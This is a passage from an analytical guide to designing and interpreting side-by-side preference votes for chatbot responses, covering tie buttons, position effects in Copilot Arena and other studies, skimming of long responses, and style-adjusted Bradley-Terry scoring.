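A prompt can also record close calls without a tie button. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asked labellers to rate two responses from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). The scale has no midpoint, so a labeller who saw a tie had to enter 4 (A is slightly better) or 5 (B is slightly better). These middle votes show which pairs were close. Eight levels are a lot for an interrupted user, but a choice between "slightly better" and "much better" might be manageable.

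Much of the evidence on how people use tie buttons comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 18.7% of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". In *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day arena held online and at a conference in San Francisco, the shares were 12.3% and 10.0% after the organisers filtered the votes. Because the voters, models and filtering differed, we can't tell from these figures whether people now use these buttons less.

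Chen and colleagues could measure how voting shifted over time because many models on Chatbot Arena never changed. They analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, the share of votes for one of the two responses fell by 1.62 points, and the share of ties barely moved. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared when the researchers compared votes from the same voter identifier over time. But across all pairs on the site, the share of these votes rose only from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, because newer and better models kept replacing old ones.

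The researchers attribute the rise in "both are bad" votes to higher standards, which is a simpler explanation than impatience. If more visitors had pressed that button to finish quickly, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes should have changed. It should have moved towards 50% if voters had become less attentive, or risen if people who used to pick at random had switched to "both are bad". The share showed no trend in 2024, when visitors cast 92% of these votes. Impatience could still explain the rise if the two effects cancelled out.

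So a rising share of "both bad" votes doesn't prove that a company's model has got worse. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons as a reference. They also suggest asking each time both which response is better and whether it is acceptable. Inside a product, asking the second question after every vote would lengthen the interruption, so it is better to ask only a small random sample of voters.

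The meaning of a tie is less clear. Counting it as half a win for each model makes sense if ties mostly occur when the models are about equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives evidence that they do. Across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, ties were more common when the remaining votes were more evenly split (the correlation between the tie rate and the size of the lead was −0.575).

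Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found instead, in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, that the gap between two models' ratings had almost no connection with the chance of a draw. Draws were 37% more likely when the user's message was very easy and 35% more likely when it was highly objective, according to labels that GPT-4.1 gave to 3,000 of the messages. For example, two models of very different ability will both correctly name the capital of France. When the researchers ignored draws in updating the ratings, the ratings predicted later votes 0.5% to 3.0% better, depending on the rating system.

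These results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation measures how consistently ties become rarer as the gap between models grows, and it can be strong even when the decrease is small. Tang and colleagues probably also counted "both are bad" votes as draws. Draws made up 30–40% of their data, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' figures, where ties and "both are bad" votes add up to 35.7%. Two models can both fail at a task even if one is better in general.

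Most arenas still count these votes as half a win for each side. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people play two browser games built by coding agents and vote for the better one, counts "tie" and "both bad" votes this way but discards skips. *CoArena* (2026) counts "both unacceptable" votes the same way in its ratings, but stores those votes under their own label because they contain information about quality that a tie does not.

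The method of counting ties matters more when people press the tie button just to dismiss the prompt. Suppose model A gets 480 votes, model B gets 320, and 200 careful users choose "tie". A's win rate is 60% if the company drops the ties and 58% if it counts them as half-wins. If another 400 users press "tie" just to leave, the first figure stays at 60% and the second falls to 55.7%. Dropping ties keeps these votes out of the result, but it also hides how often users saw no difference. The company should store every label and calculate the win rate both ways. If the two figures are far apart, it should find out who is pressing the tie button before it relies on either.

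| Option | What a careful user can express | How a user in a hurry may use it | Effect on the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A preference, however slight | Clicks either response | Counts dismissals as preferences |
| Skip before the responses | Unwillingness to compare | Leaves | Little, except through the mix of tasks |
| Skip after the responses | This comparison isn't worth the effort | Leaves | Can favour either model |
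| "Tie" | No clear difference | Avoids choosing | Moves it towards 50% as a half-win |
| "Both good" | Either response would do | Avoids choosing | Same as a tie |
| "Both bad" | Neither response is usable | Avoids choosing, or protests against the prompt | Same as a tie |

A product with room for only three buttons can offer one for each response and one to skip. It can do without a tie button because votes on close calls split about evenly, which on average gives the same win rate as counting ties as half-wins. The most useful button to add is "Both bad", because a forced choice between two wrong answers doesn't show that both were wrong.

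Users need some reason to press "both bad" honestly, though. In Showdown, the conversation apparently continues from the current model's response even though the user has just rejected it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a similar rule for the newer version of Chatbot Arena. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, two new models take over, and each continues from the previous response on its side of the screen. The opening post of *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* asks for a way to regenerate the response or combine the two. Generating a new response after "both bad" would reward honest votes, although some users would press the button just to see a third version.

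### Asking for a reason

The same user also asks for an optional comment field, for notes such as "Both were too similar". Google already stores written comments and feedback categories with votes from AI Studio. A company could require a reason, so that a careless vote takes more effort than a skip. This would discourage some careful users too, such as people typing on a phone or in a second language.

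Suppose a product collects 1,000 votes, of which 400 are careful and 600 are random, and careful users prefer model A 60% of the time. A's win rate is then 54%, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Now suppose that requiring a reason removes 80% of the random votes and half of the careful ones, leaving 120 random votes and 200 careful ones. A's win rate rises to 56.3%, but the margin of error grows to 5.4 points, so the evidence that A is better is slightly weaker. If the requirement removed only 40% of the careful votes, the evidence would be as strong as before. Requiring a reason makes more sense if the careless votes are shortcut votes, since removing those makes the result less biased.

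Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee a careful vote either. A hurried user can tick the first reason listed, and a user who chose by appearance can still tick "more accurate". An optional question shown after the product has saved the vote avoids most of these losses, since a user who ignores it has still voted. It won't deter careless voters, but the answers may reveal problems that the buttons can't, such as a response that was cut off or two responses that were practically the same.

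## Arranging the two responses, and votes that follow position

The programmer who clicked "1" to dismiss ChatGPT's comparisons was choosing by position, and position can also sway users who mean to answer properly. A position effect is a change in how likely users are to choose a response, caused by where or in what order the product shows it. It usually favours the response people see first, normally the one on the left or, on a phone, on top.

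### Why the first response gains

Survey researchers have long known that the order of the answers affects which one people pick. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, give several reasons why people who read a list favour its beginning. The early options set a standard for judging the rest. People also think more about the early options, because their minds are already full by the time they reach the later ones, and thinking about an option tends to produce reasons for choosing it. Satisficers, who take the first acceptable option, may never reach the end of the list.

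The theory predicts the opposite when an interviewer reads the options aloud, because each new option interrupts thought about the previous one and people have the most time to consider the last. People who hear a voice assistant speak two responses might therefore favour the second.

Krosnick and Alwin tested the prediction for written lists in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey in the United States. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable in a child. The analysis included 905 people who saw the usual order and 446 who saw the reverse. People chose each of the six qualities at the ends of the card more often when it was near the top, by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points. For example, 26.4% of people chose good manners when it was at the top and 10.1% when it was at the bottom. The order had a larger effect on people with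 less education and smaller vocabularies.

According to the theory, the effects should be largest when a list is long and several options seem almost equally suitable. A side-by-side prompt has only two options, but each may take a minute to read, and often both are good enough.

Eye tracking supports the idea that people give later options less attention. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, recorded where people looked while they answered a web survey. Respondents spent more time on the first few options than on the last ones, which helps explain why they tended to choose the early ones. They were also reluctant to look at options that were hidden at first. On a phone, the second of two stacked responses is often hidden until the user scrolls.

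Putting the responses side by side may slightly reduce order effects. *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, an experiment with 84 people, found that order effects in rating scales were small, and more likely when the scale was vertical than when it was horizontal. But position still affected attention in Selivanova and Krabbe's (2018) *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, where 10 people choosing between pairs of health descriptions looked slightly longer at the one on the left.

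### Copilot Arena

A position effect in a working AI product was much larger. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that suggests code at the cursor. Most such tools show one suggestion, but this one showed two from different models, one above the other. Users could press Tab to accept the top suggestion, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing if they wanted neither. Each acceptance counted as a vote. The extension randomised the order and showed nothing until both suggestions were complete.

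In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, 86% of them for the top suggestion. Because the order was random, the top suggestions should have been no better on average than the bottom ones.

Chi and colleagues considered whether users chose the top suggestion by instinct because its keystroke, Tab, is simpler. The median time to choose was 6 seconds for the top suggestion and 9 seconds for the bottom one. They concluded that choosing the top suggestion was not automatic, and that users who chose the bottom one had probably deliberated more. They also found that when users chose the bottom suggestion, they took longer if the two were similar, as people would if they were looking for the difference, but similarity had no such effect when users chose the top one.

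The similarity result is hard to reconcile with the paper's interpretation of the 7-second overall median, which is that users considered both suggestions. People who compare both before choosing the top one should also take longer when the two are alike. A simpler explanation is that many users read the top suggestion, found it good enough and stopped, which is easy to do in 6 seconds. The extra 3 seconds for the bottom one may only be time spent reading further.

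The times don't rule out the keystroke explanation either. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot, where Tab accepts a suggestion. Programmers who already knew what they wanted to write could accept or reject a short suggestion in a fraction of a second. Those unsure how to proceed sometimes opened a separate pane and compared several suggestions. A median of 6 seconds is far too slow for a pure reflex, but a user can read for 6 seconds and then press the key that has always accepted suggestions. Swapping the two keys for a random half of users would show how much of the effect comes from the key and how much from the response being on top.

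Some of the 86% may come from votes in which users had no choice. The extension showed only one suggestion when the two were identical or when one model returned nothing. The researchers removed identical pairs before they analysed similarity, so at least some of these votes were probably in the data.

### What the 86% implies

Assume that some votes always go to the top suggestion and that the rest come from users who compare the two and split evenly. The 14% of votes for the bottom suggestion, about 1,625, must then have a matching 14% among the votes for the top. That leaves 72% of all votes, about 8,355, that would have gone to the top whatever was there. If f is the always-first share:

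f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72

This is a share of votes rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. The calculation also counts each vote for the top suggestion as either a fair comparison or an automatic choice, which leaves out users who take the first suggestion they find acceptable.

Suppose model A's suggestions are good enough 40% of the time and model B's 30% of the time, independently. Users read the top suggestion and accept it if it is good enough. Otherwise they read the bottom one, and if that isn't good enough either, they keep typing.

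| Order | Users accept A | Users accept B | Users accept neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A on top, 1,000 times | 400 | 180 | 420 |
| B on top, 1,000 times | 280 | 300 | 420 |
| **Total** | **680** | **480** | **840** |

A wins 58.6% of the votes, even though no user compares the two suggestions. If every user took the top one regardless of its content, A would win 50%.

In this example the top suggestion gets only 60% of the votes. But both models continue the same code, so when one suggestion isn't what the programmer wants, the other often won't be either. If the top suggestion is good enough 30% of the time, and the bottom one is good enough in only 7% of the cases where the top one isn't, the top suggestion gets 86% of the votes. The "first acceptable" rule could therefore explain the whole effect without any reflexive votes.

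A vote cast under this rule is still careless, because it doesn't reflect a preference between the two responses. It does show that the chosen response passed the user's threshold, but only if declining is easy, as it is in Copilot Arena. If a prompt has no skip button, a click on the first response may mean only that the user wanted to leave.

A company can test whether its users always take the first response or take the first acceptable one by calculating how often they accept each model's response when it is shown first, counting ignored prompts in the total. This rate will be about the same for every model if users always take the first response, and higher for better models if they take the first acceptable one. The test would be noisy in Copilot Arena, which received only about one vote for every 390 suggestions, presumably because programmers type past most of them without looking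 at them.

### Settings where people read both

Position can have very little effect on paid annotators' verdicts. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and repeated 10% of the pairs with the two responses swapped. On average, more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same. If 72% of the verdicts had gone to the first response regardless of its content, at most 28% could have stayed the same.

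The annotators had training, earned 10 rupees per item and spent about five minutes on each. They could choose a tie, and the app asked them to record a spoken reason for each choice. Other features of the study probably raised the figure. The researchers took the majority verdict of three annotators, which can hide one person's careless answers. The models also differed widely in quality, and some produced gibberish, so many winners must have been obvious in either order.

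Reading everything may not prevent a position effect. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 paid participants each judge a debate between two AI debaters who accused different suspects in a detective story. Participants had to go through the turns in order, with a minimum time on each, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two orders were equally common, participants sided with the first speaker 61% of the time.

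This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because the study used only four mystery stories and never changed the speaking order within each one. The correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also arise if the stories where it spoke second were harder to solve.

The always-first calculation puts the three results on a common scale, though only roughly:

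| Setting | What made people consider the second option | Result | Equivalent always-first share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Copilot Arena | Nothing | 86% chose the top suggestion | 72% |
| Debates | Compulsory turns, bonus for a correct answer | 61% sided with the first speaker | 22% |
| PARIKSHA | Pay, training, a spoken reason | Over 90% of verdicts survived a swap | Under 10% |

Payment can't explain all the differences, since the debate judges were paid too. But they received the arguments one turn at a time, so the first speaker could set the standard for judging the second. PARIKSHA's annotators had two complete answers to the same question and had to justify their choice. Copilot Arena's users could finish what they were doing without looking at the second suggestion.

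A chatbot user is probably more like a Copilot Arena user than a paid annotator, because nobody pays them to compare and one acceptable response is enough for their task. But choosing either response with ordinary buttons takes equal effort, and someone who has asked a question expects to read an answer. The 86% is therefore a reason to suspect that chat votes also follow position, but it isn't an estimate of how often they do. A company that randomises the order can measure its own rate by counting how often users choose the first response.

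### Randomising the order

Random order keeps votes that follow position from favouring either model. It is cheap and should be standard in any side-by-side prompt.

Randomising the order of the responses doesn't correct the individual votes. Krosnick and Alwin made the same point about surveys, noting that randomising turns order effects into unreliability but leaves each person's answer distorted. If 72% of votes go to the first response regardless of quality, those votes contain no information about which model is better, and the company needs many more votes to detect the same difference.

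The product should randomize the order of the two responses for each prompt and store that order with the vote. If it randomizes the order only once per user, a heavy user who always clicks on the left will give every vote to the same model.

Showing each pair of models equally often in both orders is better still. An analyst can then calculate a model's win rate separately for each order and average the two. With 1,000 votes on two equal models and an 86% position effect, this reduces the margin of error from 3.1 percentage points to about 2.2, because chance imbalances in which model came first no longer add noise.

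### Adding position to the fitted model

The Bradley-Terry model can include position as an extra term, called an intercept:

P(first response wins) = 1/(1+exp(-(b+s1-s2)))

Here s1 and s2 are the scores of the models shown first and second, and b is the advantage of being first. If the scores are equal and b is about 1.8, the first response has an 86% chance of winning. Including b also corrects for pairs of models in which one happened to come first more often.

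Chi and colleagues fitted their scores without an intercept. The scores ranged only from 0.07 for the best model to −0.15 for the worst, so the best would win about 55.5% of its votes against the worst. The models may really have been that close, but a strong position effect would also narrow the gap between the scores.

How much further apart the scores should be depends on how position influences users. Suppose that model A wins 91.6% of votes when it comes first and 19.6% when it comes second. These invented figures are consistent with three estimates of how often users would prefer A if position had no influence:

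| Assumption about users | Estimated preference for A |
|---|---:|
| Position is ignored in the analysis | 55.6% |
| Everyone compares, with the same lean towards the first response | 62% |
| 72% of votes go to the first response regardless, and the rest are careful | 70% |

An intercept gives the middle estimate. The last two assumptions fit these figures equally well, so votes on this pair alone aren't enough to determine which is right. A is ahead under all three, so the choice affects only the size of its lead. An intercept also doesn't recover lost information, because it increases the uncertainty about the gap between the scores as well as the gap itself.

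A single intercept may be too crude for a product with several layouts. The advantage of being first is probably larger on a phone, where the second response is further down, than on a wide screen. Fitting a separate intercept for each layout would show whether any of them is worth redesigning.

### Buttons and loading

Voting for either response should take the same effort. The two buttons need the same size, colour and wording, and neither should be selected in advance. Copilot Arena's keys don't take equal effort, but two single keys could, provided users wouldn't press them by accident while typing. On a phone, a button directly under each response makes the first button quicker to reach. Placing both buttons below the second response at least makes users scroll past it, although they may not read it.

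Both responses should appear at the same time. If each appears as soon as it is ready, users start with the faster model's response, wherever it is on the screen. Randomising the positions doesn't correct this, because the advantage always goes to the faster model.

If a chatbot waits for both responses before showing either, the slower model determines the delay. Chi and colleagues found that users were less likely to accept either suggestion as the delay grew. They reduced the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by choosing fast pairs of models more often. Chat responses take much longer to write than a few lines of code, so a chatbot could instead display both as they are written, slowing the faster one to match the other. Users would then have something to read while they wait.

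Krosnick and Alwin suggested telling people that a question is difficult and needs extra concentration, but had not yet tested this. A short request to look at both responses is easy to add to a prompt, though a user in a hurry may skip the request too.

### Keeping only votes for the second response

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* takes a more drastic approach. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges predict programmers' preferences, partly with votes from Copilot Arena. They kept only the votes for the second suggestion, because users may accept the first with hardly any comparison. Applying this rule to all 11,604 votes would leave about 1,625, which was enough because they used about 500 examples from each source.

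Some evidence suggests that the remaining votes are good. The researchers had annotators judge 30 examples from each source, and the annotators' majority choice matched the user's on 83.3% of the Copilot Arena examples. Agreement was 70.0% for chat responses and 66.7% for code edits, which the researchers did not filter by position. With so few examples, the gap could be due to chance, and short pieces of code may be easier to agree on.

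The filter leaves only examples in which the second suggestion won, so an AI judge that always answered "second" would get every one right. Mittal and colleagues guarded against this by asking each judge twice, with the suggestions swapped, and also reporting accuracy on only the verdicts where the judge chose the same suggestion both times. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data has to leave out the intercept, which would otherwise explain every vote by position.

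The filter compares models correctly only under certain assumptions. In the example with three estimates, A gets 19.6% of the votes when it comes second, and B gets 8.4% when B comes second. If each order is equally common, A's share of the votes for the second response is 70%. This is correct if all the discarded votes were either reflexive or matched by an equal number of careful votes that the filter kept. But if everyone compares the responses and leans towards the first, they choose the second only when it seems clearly better. The true preference for A is then 62%, and the filter exaggerates A's lead.

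The filter also changes whose votes count. Patient users and tasks where the first response failed make up more of the data, while users who were happy with the first response are dropped. A company that runs its own prompts can instead keep every vote, record the order of the responses, and calculate the win rate with and without the votes for the first response. If a different model leads in each calculation, the company shouldn't name a winner until it has found out why.

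## Asking about long responses, and what users skip

Copilot Arena's suggestions were only a few lines of code, and many users still seem to have read only the first one. Chat responses can run to several screens. Comparing two that long properly takes minutes, so a user who votes within seconds must be judging by the opening lines or by how the responses look.

### How long reading takes

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Most adults fall between 175 and 300, and people reading English as a second language are slower. He also cites estimates by the reading researcher Carver of 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning, which means looking for particular words. For two responses of 400 words each, these rates give:

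| Pace | Words a minute | Time for both responses | Words covered in 15 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow reading | 175 | 4.6 minutes | 44 |
| Average reading | 238 | 3.4 minutes | 60 |
| Fast reading | 300 | 2.7 minutes | 75 |
| Skimming | 450 | 1.8 minutes | 113 |
| Scanning | 650 | 1.2 minutes | 163 |

A user who reads at an average pace and votes after 15 seconds has read about 7% of the text. One who scans for a keyword has covered only a fifth of it in that time.

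People who agree to compare long texts spend minutes on each comparison. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words. They took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, which included making six choices about qualities such as empathy and engagement. Reading both stories would take 3.5 minutes at Brysbaert's average for fiction of 260 words a minute. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds, including the six choices, and so must have read at a rate of at least about 500 words a minute. The researchers kept this student's answers, partly because the student was a professional reader with a steady pace. Removing this student's answers also changed the results no more than removing those of some slower readers.

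Even after reading for five minutes, two students made the same choice only 53.8% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Many of the pairs of stories may have been hard to choose between, or the students may have wanted different things from a story.

A quick vote can also be informative. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, enough to read about 460 words at an average pace. Their choices still put the three levels in nearly the right order (an average rank correlation of 0.908). The time a user takes to vote limits how much they can have read, but it doesn't show that a particular vote is careless, because the first line can be enough to reveal that a response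 answers the wrong question.

### Where people stop reading

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded which words people read before choosing between two responses. Their interface blurred all the text, and participants revealed it a little at a time by moving the mouse over it. The software measured how long the mouse stayed on each word, ignoring stops shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than 4 seconds. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers online and paid each of them $3 to complete a tutorial and judge 10 pairs. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The responses averaged about 136 words, because the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the material.

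Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response, but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. The researchers suggest that people often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. Stopping early saves effort when the opening is enough to decide, but it also means that a mistake in the last paragraph may not affect the vote.

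It's hard to say how much text users missed in total. The mouse stopped on only about 55% of the words in the responses, but careful readers also spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the". The remaining 45% of 136 words would be 61 words. The counts of skipped words are much lower than that, so they presumably leave out many of these small gaps.

Laboratory eye tracking shows the same difficulty. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people judged responses that averaged only 58 words, and could decline questions they knew too little about. They still didn't look directly at about half of the words. A company that counts every such word as unread will greatly overestimate skimming.

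In the mouse-tracking study, participants reread text in 54% of trials. They returned to the chosen response in 38.4% of trials and to the rejected one in 25.4%, perhaps as a last check before voting. Rereading was more common among people who agreed with each other about a pair, but switching back and forth between the two responses was more common among people who disagreed, who also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). So a user who spends a long time on the prompt may be torn between two similar responses, and their vote may not be especially reliable.

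People covered almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the answers. This is a weak test, though, because people can agree and still be wrong. If everyone stops halfway through, they all miss the same error near the end, and their agreement doesn't drop.

Interrupted users probably skip more than these participants did, because nobody instructs them to read both responses carefully and the responses they see are often longer than 136 words. But revealing text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, so participants may have skipped passages they would otherwise have read. Participants were also reading answers to other people's questions, whereas a chatbot user has a reason to finish at least one response. The tendency to neglect the end of a response is more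 likely to carry over to a chatbot than the exact number of skipped words.

### People who asked the questions themselves

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary chatbot use. Paid workers chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked language models their own questions, while a webcam estimated where they were looking. The workers compared two responses side by side in 695 cases.

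The workers paid most attention to the early part of a response. They soon reached the end of a short response and reread it, but with a long one they spent more of their time near the top. They also read the left response faster than the right one. The researchers had removed 24 of the original 83 workers, based on how little text they had looked at and how poorly they had summarised the conversation, but some of those who remained still barely read the responses. A chatbot company can't remove such people before they vote.

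The further a worker read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. This may be because people finish what they like, or because they can only give a response credit for what they have read. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that participants spent slightly more time per word on responses that earlier raters had rejected, which seems to point the other way. But those responses were also shorter, and people may read short texts more closely.

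### Cues for users who don't read

Someone who doesn't read a response can still see how long it is, whether it has headings and lists, and how it begins. They may also notice a confident tone or which response finished first. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. It also cites research in which the early part of a response disproportionately influenced people's judgments.

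Scale AI has measured some of these effects in Showdown, its leaderboard based on interrupted chats. The left response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model processes.) The figures don't add up to 100% because users could also answer "both good" or "both bad". If users treat left and right responses alike, the longer response won about 77% of the votes that named a winner.

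In English, 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, which would take an average reader another 6.3 minutes. Most people in a casual chat probably didn't spend that long on the extra text, but Scale AI doesn't report how long people took to vote.

Showdown's users also preferred responses with more Markdown, the markup language chatbots typically use for headings, lists and bold type. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't use it consistently, and they tended to rank lower. The preference for formatting isn't necessarily superficial, since a well-chosen table or list can make an answer easier to use.

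More surprisingly, responses that took longer to load did better. Scale AI suggests that users may unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking more deeply. It adds that its analysis may have missed other factors that explain the effects of length, formatting and loading time.

Other evidence on speed suggests the opposite. Copilot Arena's users became less likely to accept either suggestion as the delay grew, and *compar:IA* warns that slow responses may lose votes regardless of their content. Showdown's result may have come about because models take longer on difficult questions and the extra work sometimes improves the response. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped on harder questions but made little difference on easier ones. A model's overall score wouldn't account for this, because it averages over all questions. A company could test this explanation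 by delaying one of the two responses, chosen at random, by a few seconds, which changes the wait but not the content.

Evidence on confident tone comes from *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which analysed about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo rate the responses on most of 29 properties, and estimated how much each property affected the vote when the others were equal. Admitting the model's limits was among the three least favoured properties in all nine groups of conversations that the paper highlights. A response with fewer severe errors had a 62.9% chance of winning, but fewer minor errors gave no advantage (49.0%).

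Skimming could explain both findings, but so could other things. People can miss a small error on an unfamiliar subject however carefully they read. Chatbots also sometimes admit their limits instead of giving an answer.

### Whether a preference for length means skimming

Careful readers may prefer longer responses too. The extra text can contain an example, an exception or a step that the shorter response leaves out, and a very short response may be a refusal. A high win rate for long responses therefore doesn't prove that users are voting carelessly.

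Existing studies only partly separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* analyzes 300 matched comparisons that differed in which side was longer. Length was associated with about 66% of the preference advantage above chance, but it may also have reflected real quality. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of comparisons of clinical responses, the winners were systematically longer but not better on the qualities that matter most for safety. They could still have been better in other ways, such as by explaining more.

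Li and colleagues measured length and richness of information separately. When people asked for advice, both were among the three most favoured properties, so voters seem to favour longer answers by more than the extra information explains. However, the model rated information on a scale from 0 to 3, which is too coarse to capture everything useful in a longer answer.

A company can check whether users' preference for longer responses depends on reading time. If the longer response wins 72% of votes cast within 15 seconds but only 54% of those cast after three minutes, much of the effect comes from people who can't have read both responses. If the figures are 60% and 65% instead, skimming is a poor explanation.

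Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger, so quick votes may come from pairs in which the shorter response obviously failed. People also took longer when the text was longer (the median correlation within annotators was 0.47), so slow votes include more of the long pairs. It is therefore better to compare fast and slow votes from the same person on pairs of similar length.

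Even then, reading time may partly result from the preference, since people may finish what they like. Chang and colleagues could predict the workers' choices better from their reading and mouse movements than from the text. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, and one that also used reading behaviour was right 61% of the time. Accuracy rose to 64% when they kept only the 50 most useful features, but they had picked those features using all of the data, so that figure is probably a little high. These results don't show whether more reading would have changed the workers' choices.

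An experiment avoids most of these problems. The company takes a response, adds a paragraph that only repeats it, and shows users both versions side by side in random order. Attentive users should split evenly or prefer the original. If the padded version wins 60% of the votes, the extra length is attracting votes even though it adds no information.

A second experiment can measure how much people miss by stopping early. Some participants see a response with an obvious mistake in the first paragraph, and others see the same mistake in the last. The difference in how often the two groups reject the response shows how much less the end affects their judgment than the beginning. The experiment should use paid annotators, because a company shouldn't plant mistakes in answers that users rely on. Annotators probably read more than users do, so the difference among users may be larger.

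### Making long responses easier to compare

The simplest remedy is to ask about short responses. An average reader takes 76 seconds to read two 150-word responses, which is still a lot to ask of someone in the middle of a task, but far less than the 3.4 minutes needed for two 400-word responses.

Before generating any responses, the product should predict from the user's message whether a short answer will do, and ask for a comparison only if so. Dropping long pairs after generating them brings back the selection problem of a late skip button. Even with advance prediction, the company will get few votes on reports, long explanations and large programs, so it needs another way to evaluate those.

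The company could also instruct both models to answer in about 150 words. This removes most of the difference in length, but it tests the models under a restriction they don't normally have.

For long documents, the product could show matching excerpts, such as the two versions of a report's conclusion. Excerpts work better for paid annotators than for users, who need the whole answer anyway. Excerpts also hide problems that are visible only in the full document, such as a conclusion that contradicts the introduction.

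Highlighting the differences between two responses helps when most of their text is the same. Programmers use tools that mark the changed lines in two versions of a file, and the same display would suit two edits of a user's paragraph. It is less useful for two essays written independently, because almost every sentence differs. A language model could summarise the differences, but users might then vote based on the summary, which may contain mistakes. A company that tries this should show the summary to a random half of users and check whether it shifts votes towards one model.

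Small screens need their own layout. Two columns on a phone leave room for only a few words per line, while stacking the responses puts the second one several screens down. Tabs give each response the full width, but some users may never open the second one. The product could keep the voting buttons inactive until the user has opened both tabs, as long as the skip button always works. Users could still open a tab without reading the response.

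On larger screens, the product can put the responses in two boxes of the same height that scroll separately, as Chang and colleagues did. The boxes make a difference in length less obvious at first glance, and people have to scroll to read all of a long response. The workers' mouse positions followed their gaze closely on medium and long responses but only weakly on short ones, so a company could use mouse positions instead of a camera to estimate roughly how far people read.

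de Langis and colleagues suggest that people who design annotation tasks could add comprehension questions about the later part of each response. Paid annotators might accept this, but a chatbot user who only wanted an answer would probably resent a quiz.

### Adjusting scores for style

If long responses remain in the data, the company can adjust for style when it fits the Bradley-Terry model. For length, the formula becomes:

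P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(sA-sB+g×d)))

Here d is how many thousand tokens longer A's response is, and g is the advantage of each extra thousand tokens. Fitting the model estimates g together with the scores, and sA − sB then predicts the result for two responses of equal length. Scale AI adds terms of this kind for length, Markdown and loading time. They changed the ranks of several models considerably:

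| Model | Rank with no adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest responses and lost the most from the length adjustment. o3 gained four places when Scale AI adjusted only for its plain formatting, but returned to its original rank when Scale AI applied all three adjustments. The choice of which features to adjust for can therefore matter as much as the decision to adjust.

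The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. Showdown's 20% and 67% imply a g of about 0.6, if ties are left out and each extra thousand tokens has the same effect. Suppose model A beats model B with 60% of the votes, and its responses are always 500 tokens longer. Adjusting with this g lowers A's win rate to 52.6%. That is correct if the extra length attracts votes only from people who don't read it. If the whole length effect comes from useful content, the right figure is still 60%. If half the effect comes from useful content, the right figure is 56.3%.

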